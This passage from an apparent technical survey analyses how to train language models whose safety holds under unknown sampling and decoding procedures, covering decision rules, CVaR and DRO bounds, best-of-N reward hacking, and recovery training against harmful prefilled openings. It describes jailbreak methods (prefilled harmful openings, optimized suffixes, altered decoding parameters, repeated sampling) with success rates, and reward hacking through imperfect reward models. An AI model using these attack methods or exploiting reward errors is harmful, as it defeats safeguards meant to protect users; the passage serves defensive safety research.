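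Max-min and minimizing regret also lead to different choices in real training runs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A max-min trainer would choose epoch 20 because it improves pass@1, the lower of the two scores. A trainer who minimizes regret would stop at epoch 5, losing 0.4 points at pass@1 instead of 4.6 at pass@256.

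Training for many attempts can likewise hurt single attempts. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five separate runs. On 500 new problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. A better chance of a correct answer on any single problem improves both measures, but the two can conflict across problems because all problems share the model's weights. Like best-of-N training with a perfect verifier, training for pass@8 concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. If the adjustments that help with hard problems make the model worse at easy ones, pass@1 falls. Barakat and colleagues found that the directions in which the two objectives would move the weights were almost unrelated before training and then became opposed.

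A better training method may reduce such conflicts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports higher pass@k at every k in small-scale experiments than a method that trains for one fixed k. On a four-billion-parameter model, its results were similar or better.

### Wald and the case for max-min

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the max-min rule in 1939, in the equivalent form of minimizing the largest expected loss. He intended it for decisions where nobody can put credible probabilities on the possible states of the world. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Wald came to treat such decisions as a game against Nature. Wald conceded that Nature is not malicious, but thought it reasonable to act as if it were. An attacker does want the worst outcome, so max-min is better justified for jailbreaks than for most of the problems Wald had in mind.

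The main objection to max-min, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) call a central one, is that it depends only on the least favorable case, even when the options differ little there. If S always earned 0.07 instead of 0.3, a max-min trainer would still prefer it to G, giving up 0.87 under best-of-4 to gain less than 0.01 under worst-of-4.

Max-min can also make evidence useless, as the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1951. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one has an unknown cure rate. Any rule that might adopt the new treatment after a successful trial does worse than 50% for some cure rates below one half, because even a poor treatment can do well in a trial by chance. Always using the standard treatment guarantees 50%, so the max-min choice is to ignore the trial. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) reports that max-min commonly ignores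 trial data, while minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did better. Similarly, a developer's records of how customers use its model don't affect the max-min policy unless the developer uses them to remove a procedure from the set.

### Savage and the case for regret

Savage called max-min "ultrapessimistic" and argued that a decision-maker should be judged only on losses that a better choice could have avoided, so he measured loss as regret. Regret and max-min lead to the same choice if the best attainable value is the same in every state. They lead to different choices between S and G because the best attainable value is 0.9375 under best-of-4 and only 0.3 under worst-of-4.

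Giocoli describes another of Savage's arguments, about groups whose members disagree. Suppose one developer is certain that people will use best-of-4 and a colleague is certain that they will use worst-of-4. Choosing S means giving up 0.6375 by the first developer's estimate, and choosing G means giving up 0.2375 by the colleague's. Minimax regret is then a compromise that keeps the largest sacrifice small.

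The economist Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option nobody chooses can change which option minimax regret selects. In the table of three policies, if only the permissive and moderate policies are available, their largest regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, so the trainer chooses the permissive one. Adding the strict policy raises the best attainable safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest regrets are then 0.5 for the permissive policy, 0.3 for the moderate and 0.7 for the strict, so the trainer switches to the moderate policy, although neither it nor the permissive policy has changed. Manski replies that this inconsistency does no harm in itself, because minimax regret need never lead to an option that another option matches or beats in every state. Still, the trainer must decide which policies count as attainable, and the answer depends on the base model and the training budget. Finding the best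 value for each procedure may also require a separate training run.

Regret suits uncertainty about users better than it suits an attacker. An attacker looks for the procedure that does the most harm, regardless of how well another policy would have done. S has its largest regret under best-of-4, which no attacker would choose. By 1961, Savage himself considered the minimax theory of statistics a failure and had turned to personal probabilities.

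### Gilboa and Schmeidler: a set of probabilities

Developers usually know something about how people will use a model, even if they can't give exact probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) provides a rule for this situation. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Most people don't care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below one half.

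Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose instead that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a $100 bet on either color from the second urn is worth $40, compared with $50 for the first. They prove that a person's preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Two of these are distinctive:

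- Mixing two equally good options never makes the person worse off. A coin flip between betting on red and betting on black in the second urn wins half the time, whatever the urn contains.
- Mixing both options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

Suppose users draw with best-of-4, attackers draw with worst-of-4, and the developer believes that attackers make between 1% and 10% of requests. The lowest average value of G is then 0.85, at the 10% end, well above the 0.3 of S. S becomes the better choice only if the range extends above 73%. If the developer allows every share from 0 to 100%, the rule is the same as Wald's. How cautious the rule is therefore depends on how much the developer claims to know about the attackers' share.

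One difficulty is learning from new data. The obvious method updates each probability distribution in the set separately, but Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that this can prevent people from learning properly. A distribution that predicted the data badly stays in the set and can still determine the minimum. Halpern and Leung therefore weight the distributions and minimize the largest weighted regret. Nehring (2016) discusses critics with a more basic objection, who appear to doubt that uncertainty without definite probabilities is a sound idea.

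### What published work covers

No published work appears to train a large language model on the full max-min problem over a broad set of inference procedures. InfAlign and similar methods train for one stated procedure at a time. Ousherovitch and Tewari, for example, trained for budgets of 4, 16 and 64 draws, each with its own objective.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) is the closest work, but it trains for the worst case over data sources rather than procedures. It minimizes a model's loss on whichever source is currently the worst. Each training step reveals the loss only for the source it samples, so the algorithm has to estimate the other losses from old observations. With K sources and n steps, its total shortfall during training relative to the max-min solution grows roughly as K^(1/4) · n^(3/4), so the average shortfall per step approaches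 zero. The paper calls this shortfall regret, but it is different from Savage's regret, which measures a gap between policies.

This method would be a plausible starting point if inference procedures replaced data sources, but the value of each procedure is hard to measure. A batch of single responses gives a usable estimate of the loss on a data source, whereas a trainer needs a thousand responses to a prompt to observe one outcome of worst-of-1,000.

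## Choosing among N samples as a distribution shift

Any rule that returns one of N draws from a model can make a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. A trainer who prepares for every distribution within this limit has therefore prepared for every such rule, including rules nobody has thought of yet. This makes the max-min problem a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which already has a large theory.

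### Distributionally robust optimization

DRO looks for the decision with the best average result under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between two other approaches. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution, while robust optimization prepares for the worst single outcome. For a language model, the worst single outcome is the same for every policy, as it is with unlimited draws. DRO avoids this problem by limiting how far the distribution can move:

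maximize over π:  min_{q in Q(π)} E_{y∼q}[ r(x, y) ]

Here q is the distribution of delivered responses, and Q(π) is a set of distributions around the policy. In most DRO problems the decision changes only the loss, but here training also moves the set. This is equivalent to a problem with a fixed set, because sampling turns random numbers into responses. The original distribution of those numbers does not depend on π, and one can treat the selector as shifting it.

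Three kinds of set are common:

- A density-ratio set contains every q with q(y) ≤ N · π(y) for all responses y.
- A KL ball contains every q whose KL divergence from π is at most some radius ρ.
- A Wasserstein ball contains every q that an opponent can make from π by moving probability between responses at a limited total cost. Moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance between the two responses.

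A Wasserstein ball can include responses that the policy never gives. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) presents this as an advantage over KL balls, which exclude any outcome with zero probability under the original distribution. Including such outcomes makes sense for sensor readings or demand forecasts, where a value may be missing from the data by chance, but a selector can only return a response that was sampled.

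Making harmful answers rarer also does little to lower the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer are at distance 1 and the radius is 0.1. The opponent can then change 10% of all responses from refusals to harmful answers. If the policy answers harmfully on 0.5% of draws, the worst case is 10.5%, and cutting that rate to 0.005% only lowers the worst case to about 10%. A Wasserstein ball would suit a system that edits responses after drawing them, provided someone can define a sensible distance between texts.

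### Why selection multiplies a probability by at most N

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule as any way of choosing one of N draws, which may depend on the draws in any way and may include chance. The proof of the limit takes one line. Let A be any set of responses, such as all harmful ones. The rule delivers a response from A only if it returns some draw y_j and that draw is in A, so

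q(A) = Σ_j P( y_j is in A and the rule returns y_j ) ≤ Σ_j P( y_j is in A ) = N · π(A)

Taking A to be a single response gives q(y) ≤ N · π(y).

The proof holds however the rule ranks responses, so it covers a reward model with unknown errors, a user who prefers short answers, a program with a bug that reverses the ranking, and an attacker who knows which answer is most harmful. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one follows π.

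The limit holds only if the system returns a draw unchanged. A program that merges several responses can produce text that π would almost never produce. The limit also doesn't cover a change of temperature, which changes the distribution of every draw. If the system always samples at temperature 0.7, the trainer can apply the limit by defining π as the distribution at that temperature.

### The worst case is CVaR at level 1/N

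An opponent who can multiply each probability by at most N will put as much probability as possible on the worst responses. He gives the worst response N times its original probability, does the same for the next worst, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. By then he has used exactly the worst 1/N of the original distribution. His result is the average reward over that fraction, which is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level 1/N:

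min over q ≤ N · π of E_q[r]  =  CVaR_{1/N}(r)

Every selection rule gives a distribution in this set, so the average reward under any rule is at least CVaR at level 1/N. At N = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as N grows it approaches the reward of the worst possible response. Writers on finance often number the levels in reverse, so their CVaR at 0.99 is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes.

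Suppose a policy gives responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and a selector chooses among four draws:

| Reward | One draw | Worst-of-4 | Worst distribution with q ≤ 4π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 53% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The opponent in the last column quadruples the 10% to 40% and fills the remaining 60% with responses of reward 0.5. No real selector can quite do this, because all four draws have reward 1 in 13% of cases.

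The trainer should compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average. Suppose a model always refuses 99 requests out of a hundred and responds harmfully to the other one half the time. With N = 4, the limit allows a harm rate of 100% on that one request, or 1% averaged over all requests. If the trainer pools all the responses, the overall harm rate is 0.5% and the limit allows 2%. Pooling also lets the opponent make the dangerous request more common, which selecting among responses cannot do.

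### How much the bound overstates harm

If a response is harmful with probability p, worst-of-N delivers harm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the CVaR bound is min(1, Np). For p = 0.5%:

| N | Worst-of-N | CVaR bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 5% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 39% | 50% | 1.27 |
| 200 | 63% | 100% | 1.58 |
| 400 | 87% | 100% | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 100% | 1.01 |

The ratio of the bound to the true probability is highest at p = 1/N. Below that point, the bound rises in proportion to p while the true probability rises more slowly, because some sets of draws contain several harmful answers and the attacker needs only one. Above it, the bound stays at 100% while the true probability keeps rising toward it. The ratio's peak value is 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N), which increases with N but never exceeds e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

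The same limit holds when harm is graded by any non-negative score. The proof uses rejection sampling (von Neumann, 1951). Let q be the worst distribution with q ≤ N · π. The attacker goes through his N draws and accepts each response y with probability q(y) / (N · π(y)), which is at most 1. Each draw has a 1/N chance of acceptance, and accepted responses follow q exactly. He accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is above 63% for every N, so his average harm is at least 63% of the average under q. Worst-of-N always keeps the most harmful draw, so its average harm is at least as high as his.

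The attacker gets closer to q with more draws. Block and Polyanskiy show that N · log(1/δ) draws are enough to accept a response with probability at least 1 − δ, so an attacker with about 4.6N draws can reproduce the worst distribution for N with 99% probability.

The attacker can also match the bound exactly if his limit applies to the average number of draws per request. The bound still holds because he decides whether to draw again based only on earlier draws, so each draw he makes is harmful with probability p. Suppose p is 0.5% and he can make an average of 100 draws per request. On about half of the requests he draws until he succeeds, which takes 200 draws on average, and on the others he stops after one. He then gets a harmful answer to 50% of requests, compared with 39% if he makes exactly 100 draws on each. CVaR at level 1/100 is therefore the right measure for someone with a fixed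 total number of draws and many requests to try.

The factor of 1.58 also limits how much a trainer can lose by using CVaR in place of worst-of-N. The policy with the least harm under the CVaR bound has worst-of-N harm at most 1.58 times the lowest that any available policy achieves. This guarantee ignores the KL penalty and applies only to harm, not to safety. In the example at N = 200, the bound is consistent with a refusal rate of zero, although the true rate is 37%.

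At N = 200, cutting p from 2% to 0.5% reduces the attacker's success from 98% to 63%, but the CVaR bound stays at 100%, so training to lower the bound would not reward this improvement. When the harm rate starts high, it is better to begin with a small N and raise it as harmful answers become rarer.

### Rank-based rules and coherent risk measures

CVaR allows for any rule at all, but a trainer may know more about the selector. Many rules depend only on how responses rank by reward. If R(u) is the reward of the response at rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the value under such a rule is a weighted average:

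V = ∫₀¹ w(u) · R(u) du

Worst-of-N has weights w(u) = N(1 − u)^(N−1), from the density given earlier. CVaR at level α puts weight 1/α on ranks below α and zero on ranks above it. If the weights never increase as responses get better, V is a spectral risk measure, a concept that *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) credits to Acerbi (2002). Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

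Spectral risk measures belong to the larger class of coherent risk measures, which Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 by four conditions. In terms of rewards, these are:

- Raising the reward of some outcomes never lowers the value.
- Adding a fixed amount to every reward adds the same amount to the value.
- Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- The value of the sum of two rewards is at least the sum of their separate values, since a bad result on one may coincide with a good result on the other.

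Kuhn and colleagues describe the connection with DRO: apart from a technical continuity condition, the coherent risk measures are exactly the worst-case averages over sets of distributions. In 2001, Shigeo Kusuoka proved a more specific result for measures that depend only on how often each reward occurs. Each of them is the lowest value over some set M of CVaR mixtures:

V = min_{μ in M} ∫ CVaR_α dμ(α)

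Each mixture μ corresponds to one way of weighting ranks. Any set of weightings that favor low ranks defines a coherent risk measure (*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, 2021), so a trainer who hedges over a set of rules with such weightings is optimizing one.

Suppose an attacker might use worst-of-2 on every request, or worst-of-100 on a tenth of requests and single draws on the rest. The worse option for the developer depends on the policy:

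| Harm per draw | Worst-of-2 on all requests | Worst-of-100 on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 51% | 37% |

Each column comes from a spectral risk measure. The higher figure in each row comes from a risk measure that is coherent but not spectral. Under a spectral risk measure, each further percentage point of harm per draw adds no more to the result than the one before. But the higher figure rises about twice as fast once harm per draw passes 10%, where worst-of-2 becomes the worse option.

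Different sets of rules can also define the same objective. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) notes that a coherent risk measure can have several Kusuoka representations. A trainer can leave out any rule that is not the worst for any policy without changing the objective.

Some rules favor ranks other than the lowest. Best-of-N gives the most weight to the best responses, and a rule that keeps the middle of three draws gives the most to average ones. These rules still fit the theory if the trainer doesn't know which scores the selector uses, because the trainer then has to consider that the scores might place harmful responses at whichever ranks the rule favors. For best-of-N, the scores could be exactly reversed, which turns it into worst-of-N. Knowing the form of the rule helps even if its scores are unreliable, since the middle-of-three rule can make a response at most 1.5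 times as likely under the worst possible scores, while an arbitrary choice among three can make it three times as likely.

*Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) assigns each spectral risk measure an equivalent CVaR level, which helps in choosing a single level to stand in for worst-of-N. The equivalent level depends on how harm is distributed. For worst-of-100, it is 1.98% if harm is spread evenly between its lowest and highest values, and 1.52% if harm has an exponential tail. The level approaches 1/N, here 1%, as extreme harm becomes more common. Using 1/N is therefore cautious for mild harms and close to exact when a few responses cause most of the harm.

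### What a KL ball assumes

CVaR ignores every response above its cutoff. A KL ball instead produces weights that change smoothly with the reward. The worst distribution in the ball has the form

q(y) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( −η · r(x, y) )

where a larger radius ρ means a larger η. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use the standard formula for the worst case, which reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number. Stated for rewards, it is

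min over KL(q ‖ π) ≤ ρ of E_q[r]  =  max_{η>0} { −(1/η) · log E_π[exp(−η · r)] − ρ/η }

For the policy whose responses have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, setting η = 2 changes the responses' probabilities from 10%, 30% and 60% to 34%, 38% and 28%. The average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.47, but the best responses still have some probability.

These weights reverse ordinary alignment training, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β). An opponent with η = 1/β would undo ideal training and recover the reference policy.

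A KL ball of radius log N contains every distribution that a selector can produce from N draws, because q ≤ N · π implies a KL divergence of at most log N. But it also contains distributions that no selector can come close to, especially for rare harms:

| Harm per draw | Worst-of-100 | CVaR bound, N = 100 | KL ball, ρ = log 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 50% | 92% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 38% |

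KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a one-in-a-million response common takes only a few times as much divergence as making a 0.5% response equally common. A trainer who uses this KL ball would see little benefit from reducing harm from 0.5% to one in a million, although the reduction would almost eliminate the risk from an attacker with 100 draws. The density-ratio set therefore describes selection better. A KL ball with a smaller radius may still be useful in training, because its weights use information from all the samples, but its worst case no longer covers every selector.

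### Selection by an imperfect reward model

The density-ratio limit also explains why best-of-N can get worse as N grows, even when the developer runs it with good intentions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that selects responses by a reward model but is judged by a true reward it cannot observe. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary draws. Selection can make the responses with the largest errors up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected responses can reach N · ε², and the average error can reach √N · ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit on the average error is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the whole range, at N = 10,000.

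A larger N also makes it more likely that at least one draw is good. How many draws this takes depends on coverage, which measures how well the model's own responses include those of a better comparison policy π*. Huang and colleagues define it as the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π*. If this coverage coefficient is C, the shortfall of best-of-N relative to π* is at most roughly

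C/N + √N · ε

when constants and logarithms are left out. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.04 at N = 16, falls to 0.22 at about N = 220 and is back to 1.00 at N = 10,000.

Even with the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. At the ε^(2/3) rate, reducing ε a thousandfold reduces the shortfall only a hundredfold. Best-of-N achieves the better rate if the maximum of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is moderate, because rejection sampling can imitate π* with a number of draws about equal to that maximum times a logarithmic factor.

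Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-N that weights responses in proportion to how far their estimated reward exceeds a threshold and never returns those below it. This limits the density ratio to a value the developer chooses, however many draws the system makes. They tested it with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on grade-school math problems. With 8,192 draws and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model without selection, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their experiments were not statistically significant.

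Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-N is close to optimal when measured by win rate. They object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error without changing which response best-of-N selects. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two ordinary responses differently. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has the lowest possible shortfall in win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the alternative or needed fewer draws.

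Both papers agree that too large an N leads to reward hacking. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by estimated reward. This is the reverse of CVaR, which averages over the worst fraction. Suppose 0.1% of responses are bad but exploit an error that gives them the highest scores. Best-of-10,000 will almost certainly return one of them, while choosing at random from the top 1% returns one about 10% of the time. Drawing more responses does not raise that figure, because the density ratio stays near 100.

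The earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues is more relevant to safety because it uses absolute reward. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can rank almost all pairs correctly and still lead to a large loss in average reward. Developers usually test reward models on pairs of ordinary responses, so a good test result gives little assurance about the rare responses that selection favors.

### DRO against other kinds of change

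Most work that applies DRO to language models addresses a different kind of uncertainty. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, hedge against users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. They place Wasserstein, KL and χ² uncertainty sets around the data (χ² divergence averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1), and describe 2025 papers that did the same for other training algorithms. Jin and colleagues address changes in wording, format and language. Their method gives more weight to the parts of responses with the highest training loss, and with KL weights it raised accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming test from 37.8% to 40.5%. They ran their programming tests with greedy decoding, so the gains don't show whether the method helps when one of several samples is selected.

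DRO can also protect against errors in the reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, draw on a proof that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is already a max-min problem. The opponent in that problem subtracts an amount ΔR(y) from the reward of each response, subject to

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( ΔR(y)/β ) ≤ 1

The adversary can subtract at most β · log(1/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of any one response, which is 0.7β for a response with probability 50% under the reference model and 6.9β for one with probability 0.1%. Ordinary alignment training therefore hedges against overrated responses, especially rare ones, but it assumes the user receives only one sample.

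## Decoders that alter partial outputs or generation order

A selector that picks from N samples can make a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it can only choose among responses the model has produced. This limit doesn't apply to a decoder that intervenes during generation. Suppose a harmful answer starts with an opening that the model produces once in a billion draws, but the model completes the answer 90% of the time once that opening is in place. An attacker who can only sample needs about a billion draws to get the answer, while a decoder that writes the opening itself and lets the model continue gets it in nine attempts out of ten.

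Changing every token's distribution a little has a similar effect. If a decoder makes each token 10% more likely, a 100-token response becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. Greedy decoding can increase a response's probability far more. If each of the 100 tokens has probability 0.51, the whole response has probability 6 × 10⁻³⁰ under ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding returns it every time.

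A low harm rate over whole responses does not protect against these decoders. The policy has to behave safely given any partial output a decoder could create, including those the policy itself would almost never write.

### A game at every token

The max-min problem now becomes a game in which the opponent can act at each token. Let V(y_<t) be the average reward still to be expected after the tokens y_<t if the opponent does as much damage as he can from there on. For a complete response, V is the reward. For a partial one,

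V(y_<t) = min_{q in Q} Σ_v q(v) · V(y_<t, v)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and Q contains every next-token distribution that the decoder can produce from π(·|x, y_<t). One computes V backwards from the complete responses. The trainer wants a policy that maximizes V before the first token.

If the decoder can only change the temperature, Q contains the policy's next-token distribution at each allowed temperature. This makes the game somewhat too pessimistic, because the opponent can pick a new temperature at every token, while most software keeps one for the whole response. If the decoder can write any token at any point, V is the reward of the worst possible response, whatever the policy does, so the trainer has to limit the opponent, as with unlimited draws.

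Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, set such a limit for simulated robots. At each step the opponent replaces the agent's action with probability ρ, and otherwise the agent's own action goes ahead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the equation for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For a language model that gets its reward at the end, it becomes

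V(y_<t) = (1 − ρ) · Σ_v π(v|x, y_<t) · V(y_<t, v) + ρ · min_v V(y_<t, v)

As an example, take two policies that both start a harmful answer with probability 0.1%. After a harmful first token, the shallow policy returns to a refusal 10% of the time and the deep policy 90% of the time. If the opponent can interfere only with the first token, the chances of a safe response are:

| Who picks the first token | Shallow policy | Deep policy |
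|---|---|---|
| The policy | 99.91% | 99.99% |
| The opponent, 5% of the time | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| The opponent, always | 10% | 90% |

Ordinary sampling hardly distinguishes the two policies, although one of them is nine times as likely to recover.

Over a longer response, even a weak opponent exposes the difference. Suppose a 100-token response counts as harmful once it contains five harmful tokens in a row, and the opponent has a 1% chance of replacing each token with a harmful one. A policy that always continues the harmful text the opponent starts gives a harmful response 62% of the time. A policy that returns to its refusal at the next token gives a harmful response about once in 100 million, because the opponent has to replace five tokens in a row.

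Tessler and colleagues prove that this game has the same value whichever side commits first, and that the agent has a deterministic optimal policy. The opponent's replacement doesn't depend on what the agent would have done at that step, so the agent may as well take the best action available. A language model can't simply adopt a deterministic policy, because the KL penalty favors some variety and users want it. Temperature and other decoders that reweight tokens can do little with a harmful token if the policy puts almost all its probability on a refusal, but the replacement game doesn't capture this limit. Its opponent can insert the harmful token even if the policy gives it no probability, so the only defense is to recover afterwards.

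In most of the robot tasks, agents trained against an opponent did better than ordinary ones, even when nothing disturbed them. They also coped better with robots of unfamiliar mass, a disturbance different from the one in training. In the pole-balancing task, agents trained with replaced actions did worse than ordinary ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the opponent may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task.

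The exact method does not scale to text because the number of training episodes in Liu and colleagues' guarantee grows at least in proportion to the number of states. Every partial output of a language model is a state, so the guarantee would require far too many episodes. Researchers have instead trained language models directly to recover, using a sample of partial outputs.

### Shallow alignment

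Recovery needs separate training because ordinary alignment training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that the per-token KL divergence between aligned models and the unaligned models they came from, measured on harmful answers, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

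A second experiment shows how strongly the first words of a response affect whether the rest is harmful. The unaligned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the same model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A model that has learned only to begin with those words will therefore look well aligned in ordinary tests. Harmful openings also affected the aligned version, which gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when it continued from the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time when it continued from the first 40.

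The standard objective does not require this shallowness, because the factor exp(r/β) in its exact solution also reweights the continuations of any partial output. Suppose the reference policy recovers from a harmful opening 1% of the time, and that recovering has reward 1 and continuing the harmful output has reward 0. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy would recover 36% of the time, which is much more often but still far from safe.

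Real training falls short of this because it rarely includes harmful openings. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the policy produces, so once the policy refuses reliably, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening and gets no penalty for continuing one. Qi and colleagues add that people who write example answers don't naturally start a refusal halfway through a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason. When a model trains to imitate a refusal, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An unaligned model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the signal there is strong. Once the refusal is under way, the model can predict much of the rest, and the signal weakens. Lyu and colleagues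 prove that training stays shallow if p gets close to 1 at later positions. In the models they measured, p leveled off at around 0.5, so the effect was present but weaker than in the proof. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also trace the problem to a training signal that fades along the response. Extra training on the undertrained regions cut attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, by 48% to 98%.

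### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to create the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal s. The training text contains the first k tokens of h and then switches abruptly to s, and the model learns to produce the refusal from that point:

minimize over π:  0.2 · E[ −log π(s | x, h_≤k) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

Half the time k is 0, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ paired with its own earlier answers y′, so that it keeps answering them as before. In the game, the opponent writes the first k tokens and the policy writes all the rest.

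Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 safety examples. They then tested the model on fixed openings, which it had trained on, and on two kinds of attack absent from its training. The first uses a computer search to find a string that, when appended to the request, brings out a compliant opening. The second varies decoding parameters such as temperature and top-p until a harmful answer appears.

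| Attack (test set) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered decoding parameters (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered decoding parameters (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

General quality fell slightly. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

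The last two rows are the most relevant to unknown decoders, because training did not vary temperature or top-p. The transfer makes sense if all these attacks succeed by getting the model past its first few words. Changed decoding parameters make an unusual opening more likely, and the model has learned to recover from those. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer among attacks on the opening, but not among decoders in general. Even among these attacks, optimized suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests.

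Protection also fades as the harmful opening gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with harmful openings of 500 tokens, five times the maximum in Qi and colleagues' recipe. The model refused 47% to 61% of the time on four test sets, compared with at most 1.3% without recovery training. The count includes only refusals with standard wording in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss cases where the model changed course later or in other words.

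Zhang and colleagues' own solution changes the decoder, not the weights. At regular intervals, it inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and checks the model's internal state there for signs of harmful content. This stopped nearly all harmful continuations at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. A company that serves its own model can use this check, but anyone running downloaded weights can omit it, so it can't replace training against an unknown decoder.

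Some later training methods affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this depth by comparing the probabilities that an unaligned and an aligned model give each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary training made a typical token of that response about 27 times less likely, and training in stages made it about 8,000 times less likely. However, this measure covers only one wording of the response, and the model could still express the same content in other words.

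### Refusing and unlearning together

Recovery training raises the probability of a refusal but lowers that of the harmful answer only indirectly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, do both. Their method, DOOR, minimizes the average of

−log π(s | x, h_<k) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(h|x) / π_ref(h|x) ) )

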